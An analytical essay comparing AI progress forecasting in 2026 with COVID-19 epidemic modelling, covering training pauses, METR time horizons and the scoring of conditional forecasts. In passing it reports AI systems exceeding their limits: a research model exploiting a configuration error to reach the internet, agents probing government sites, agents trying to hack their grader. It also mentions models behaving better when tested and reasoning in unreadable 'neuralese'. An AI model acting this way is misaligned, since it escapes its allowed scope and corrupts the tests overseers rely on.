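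In September a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*).

Reuters reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI was therefore responding to test results rather than to an incident or a forecast. By late November it had released a later model, Astra 6.2, so the decision may have delayed the next release by only a month or two.

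Amodei's September essay is a better candidate for a response to a forecast. He gave two reasons for slowing down, the recent acceleration and the Hugging Face incident. He acknowledged that the incident had hurt nobody and caused little economic damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar motives might be able to take over the entire internet. The response can't be attributed to the incident or the forecast alone, because both contributed to it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) cautions that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

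Amodei was also acting on his own expectations, so this was not a reflexive forecast in the usual sense. That distinction also matters for Anthropic's next step. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, until at least January. According to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026), he stressed that no security incident had prompted the decision.

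Anthropic had made its original decision to delay before METR published its report and the AI Futures Project used it to call for a pause, although the announcement came 25 days after the report and 20 days after the call. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus for investors, filed on 26 October. Earlier forecasts, including AI 2027, may have influenced the company, but there is no direct evidence of this.

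The length of the delay is also hard to know. Anthropic says that it moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, but nobody outside the company had seen the November date. The blogger believes that Anthropic did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the length of the delay depends on when Anthropic would otherwise have started, which only Anthropic knows.

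So far the responses in AI have been small compared with those to COVID-19. British adults cut their contacts by 74% in March 2020. In AI, some training runs stopped for days or weeks while other work continued. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued small-scale research while it delayed pretraining its next model, though it also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted calls for a slowdown with METR's findings.

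### A pause or a slower trend

Suppose AI systems can now complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. METR calls this length a system's time horizon and measures it at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The table compares three possible futures, with horizons in hours.

| Case | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every four months | 45 | 128 | 1,024 |
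| Six-month pause, then doubling every four months | 16 | 45 | 362 |
| Doubling every seven months | 29 | 52 | 172 |

After a year, a forecaster who had predicted a horizon of 128 hours would find one near 50. Companies might have stopped for half a year, or nobody might have stopped and the forecaster had overestimated the growth rate. The first explanation gives 45 hours and the second gives 52, a difference too small to rely on in measurements of this kind. A year later, however, the horizons they lead to would differ by a factor of two.

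Measuring the horizon during the year would help, since after six months it is 16 hours in one case and 29 in the other. But developers often release models months apart, so a gap without progress may look like an ordinary wait between releases. If the pause comes in the second half of the year, the horizon still matches the forecast at six months, when it is 45 hours. Records of when and how completely companies stopped training would be much better evidence than the horizons.

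Even such records would not show whether the forecast had caused the pause.

The pauses of 2026 were too short to show up in such data. With a doubling time of 4 months, stopping all progress for 11 days would reduce the horizon after a year from 128 hours to 120, and stopping it for six weeks would reduce it to 101. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. A doubling time of 4.5 months would give 102 hours without any pause, so the half-month difference between their estimates changes the result about as much as a six-week stop. Both had used 5.5 months before that update, which would give 73 hours.

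A pause, like a lockdown, also affects growth only until people resume what they were doing. In the table, the paused trend then grows as fast as before but stays six months behind. If researchers find better methods during the pause and apply them afterwards, the paused trend may catch up.

### Scoring a conditional AI forecast

The AI Futures Project had never made clear whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed that they did not. In August 2026 the project decided to forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible, which it considered more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were. Epidemic modellers call such conditional forecasts projections.

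The forecasters gave dates for an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

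These dates will be hard to score. No company is likely to face the choice in the definition, so researchers will have to infer what a company would choose. The dates also assume that development proceeds at maximum speed. If the Automated Coder arrives sooner than expected, that counts against the forecast, because deliberate slowdowns can hardly have brought it forward. But the forecasters can attribute a late arrival to slowdowns unless someone has measured them.

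After a slowdown, the forecasters could check the August model by rerunning it with the compute that companies actually used, as Hellewell suggested for epidemic projections. They have taken a useful step towards this by making their model explicitly simulate the leading developer's training run, partly to estimate how policies that limit compute would affect progress.

In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A speed-up that large by November had a probability below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive of the three.

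Howerton and colleagues evaluate epidemic scenarios by first checking whether the assumptions held. The August assumption did not quite hold, because OpenAI paused its training and Anthropic delayed pretraining. If these decisions had any effect, they should have made progress slower than projected, but the estimated speed-up was larger than projected, so the unmet assumption can't explain the error. Likewise, the departure from the vaccination assumptions can't explain the error in the Scenario Modeling Hub's Delta projections.

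On the usual squared-error scale, a perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and a forecast of 4% for something that happens scores 0.92. That last score is bad, but it comes from a single forecast, and the forecasters chose this quantity after seeing that it was surprising. The Forecast Hub, by contrast, could judge a team on thousands of predictions selected in advance.

The outcome is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration between a factor of 1.3 and a factor of 3, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. If that share applies to the logarithm of the acceleration, AI's contribution is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, when the overall factor is 2, but only about 1.2 when it is 1.3. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but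 that the company removed the most important evidence from the published version. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate they are using to score another estimate.

The forecasters then kept only the model runs that matched the new figure. This moved the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would replace a company's human researchers as well as its coders, to February 2027. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Resetting to recent data helped epidemic models, but its benefit here is less clear, because Lifland and colleagues could not work out why the August model had been wrong.

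### Forecasts meant to change what happens

All the forecasters who contributed to the November update now think that the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same article they urge companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development, which would make that assumption false. The forecast and the advice are consistent, and the philosophers' comparison of Report 9 with a doctor's warning fits them well. But if companies follow the advice, nobody will find out directly whether the forecast was right.

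In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wrote the scenario partly because it had seen no good ones that tried to play events all the way through. Not everyone on the team expected events to move that fast. One member wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers might think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast. If 2027 passes without superintelligence, the more likely outcome will have occurred, and it would have been more likely even if nobody had read the scenario.

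The team also hoped to influence events. A passage in *ai 2027*, a compilation of posts from Astral Codex Ten, discusses "neuralese", a way for AI systems to reason in internal codes that people can't read. The writer hopes that researchers who consider adopting neuralese will remember that this decision "doomed humanity" in the scenario. If they then decide against it, the scenario will be less accurate because it influenced them as the team had hoped.

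The group's next scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, published in July 2026, is openly meant to do this. The AI Futures Project describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo also testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September, according to the AI Futures Project's blog. Comparing Plan A with events would show whether governments took the advice, but would reveal little about the group's skill at forecasting.

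### Where the comparison with COVID-19 is weak

COVID-19 forecasters could learn from several waves in dozens of countries and every American state. AI forecasters have only one history to learn from, with a handful of leading developers. Some quantities, such as revenue and benchmark scores, can be measured every few months, but events such as the arrival of an Automated Coder may happen only once. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan needed data from a whole wave to estimate how the public responded, and AI forecasters may never have comparable data.

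Epidemiologists also knew the mechanism by which epidemics spread, which is that infectious people infect susceptible ones, though they disagreed about contact rates. AI forecasters have no equally well-established equations, and they must extend their models to systems unlike any that exist.

COVID-19 deaths gave people a frequent and fairly clear signal. Serious harm from AI may come late or without warning. The events of 2026 suggest that some warning is possible, because the Hugging Face attack did little damage but still led companies to change what they were doing. But such incidents are much harder to interpret than a death count. People can disagree about whether an incident shows a dangerous tendency or an ordinary security failure, and the next failure may be of a different kind.

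Deaths from COVID-19 fell when people became careful, and this caution held many epidemics on a plateau. Caution by AI companies does not reduce AI capability, and at best stops it from rising for a while. There is therefore no good reason to expect caution to hold AI progress at a steady level in the same way.

The incentives are different too. Someone who avoids a crowded shop during an epidemic gets most of the benefit, but a company that delays a training run shares the added safety with its competitors and may lose its lead. Lotz notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged this disadvantage. It may not always be large, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning its delay made headlines, though a stock index was adding the company that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors saw the delay.

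Alarm about AI can even speed up its development when developers or countries are competing. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead induces others to race towards superintelligence. A government may also respond by racing if it sees a forecast that a rival country will soon have overwhelmingly powerful AI. An AI forecaster therefore can't assume even the direction of the response, as Record and Pershing could in their epidemic model.

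Governments may respond too slowly to affect what happens within the forecast period. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. This argument is less convincing after an incident, when companies have paused within weeks, although they did so voluntarily and were not required to by law.

An AI system may recognise a test and behave better than it would in normal use, a problem epidemiologists did not face because a coronavirus does not behave differently when someone tests for it. According to Amodei, the agents in the Hugging Face incident also tried to hack into the program that graded their performance. A good test result can therefore mean that a system is safe, that it has recognised the test or that it has tampered with the score.

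### Trend extrapolation, scenarios and resilience

Simple extrapolation can be hard to beat. On the Forecast Hub, most teams' forecasts of state-level cases were no more accurate than assuming that cases would stay flat. The AI equivalent is to assume that a growth rate will continue, as the AI Futures Project's simplest model explicitly does. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made coding twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would require a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

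This date clearly depends on the starting speed-up and the doubling time. Kokotajlo also cites a METR study that found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 with the same doubling time moves the date to about May 2029. Uncertainty about the present speed-up therefore moves the date by a year, even before considering any pause or law.

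The August forecasters were somewhat reassured that coding speed, revenue and time horizons all led to similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing beliefs.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trends themselves are misleading. Test designers prefer tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, whereas real work is messier. The length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend or AI 2027 implied. METR's November estimate does not refute this, because it measured progress on well-specified tests, and Naam had little data from Anthropic. Both findings can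 be right if AI is improving quickly on well-specified tasks and slowly on messy ones. A forecaster then has to say which kind of task matters for the outcome.

None of these trends includes a rule for when people will intervene. Extrapolation is therefore most useful over a few months, when most of the relevant chips and models already exist, and for targets that companies can't change quickly. Over several years, it is better read as one scenario, in which nobody decides to slow down.

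Scenarios are more useful for choosing a policy. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days. Forecasters could compare development with and without the longer wait, first assuming that AI contributes a great deal to research and then that it contributes little. The more AI contributes, the larger the wait's effect and its drawbacks. The comparison would show whether the case for the longer wait depends on AI speeding up research, which is disputed, just as the Scenario Modeling Hub's rounds on boosters showed whether the case for boosters depended on a new variant.

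To avoid the weakness of Report 9, the comparison would also need to include what companies would do without the rule. If they would pause after an incident anyway, the rule would not be responsible for part of the benefit. The dispute over SPI-M-O's Omicron scenarios suggests that the forecasters should also attach probabilities to their scenarios, at least under each policy.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should not stake much on uncertain predictions of catastrophe and should make society better able to withstand and recover from harms that nobody foresaw. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, are worth having whether AI progresses quickly or slowly. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, expects much faster progress than they do but reaches a partly similar conclusion. He thinks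 a plan is bad if it depends on superintelligence not arriving in 2027, and also if it fails when superintelligence takes longer.

The University of Illinois outbreak supports the argument for resilience. The university could cope with a wrong forecast because frequent testing revealed the error while there was still time to act.

However, resilience depends on having that time. If Amodei is right that agents could soon take over much of the internet, recovering afterwards might be very difficult, and governments would need to act on a forecast before the evidence was clear. Even with resilience, deciding how much to spend on defences requires some idea of what is likely to happen.

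Forecasting AI also depends on measurement. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, which could provide some of the early information that testing gave the universities. According to Mother Jones, such access still depends on company policies.
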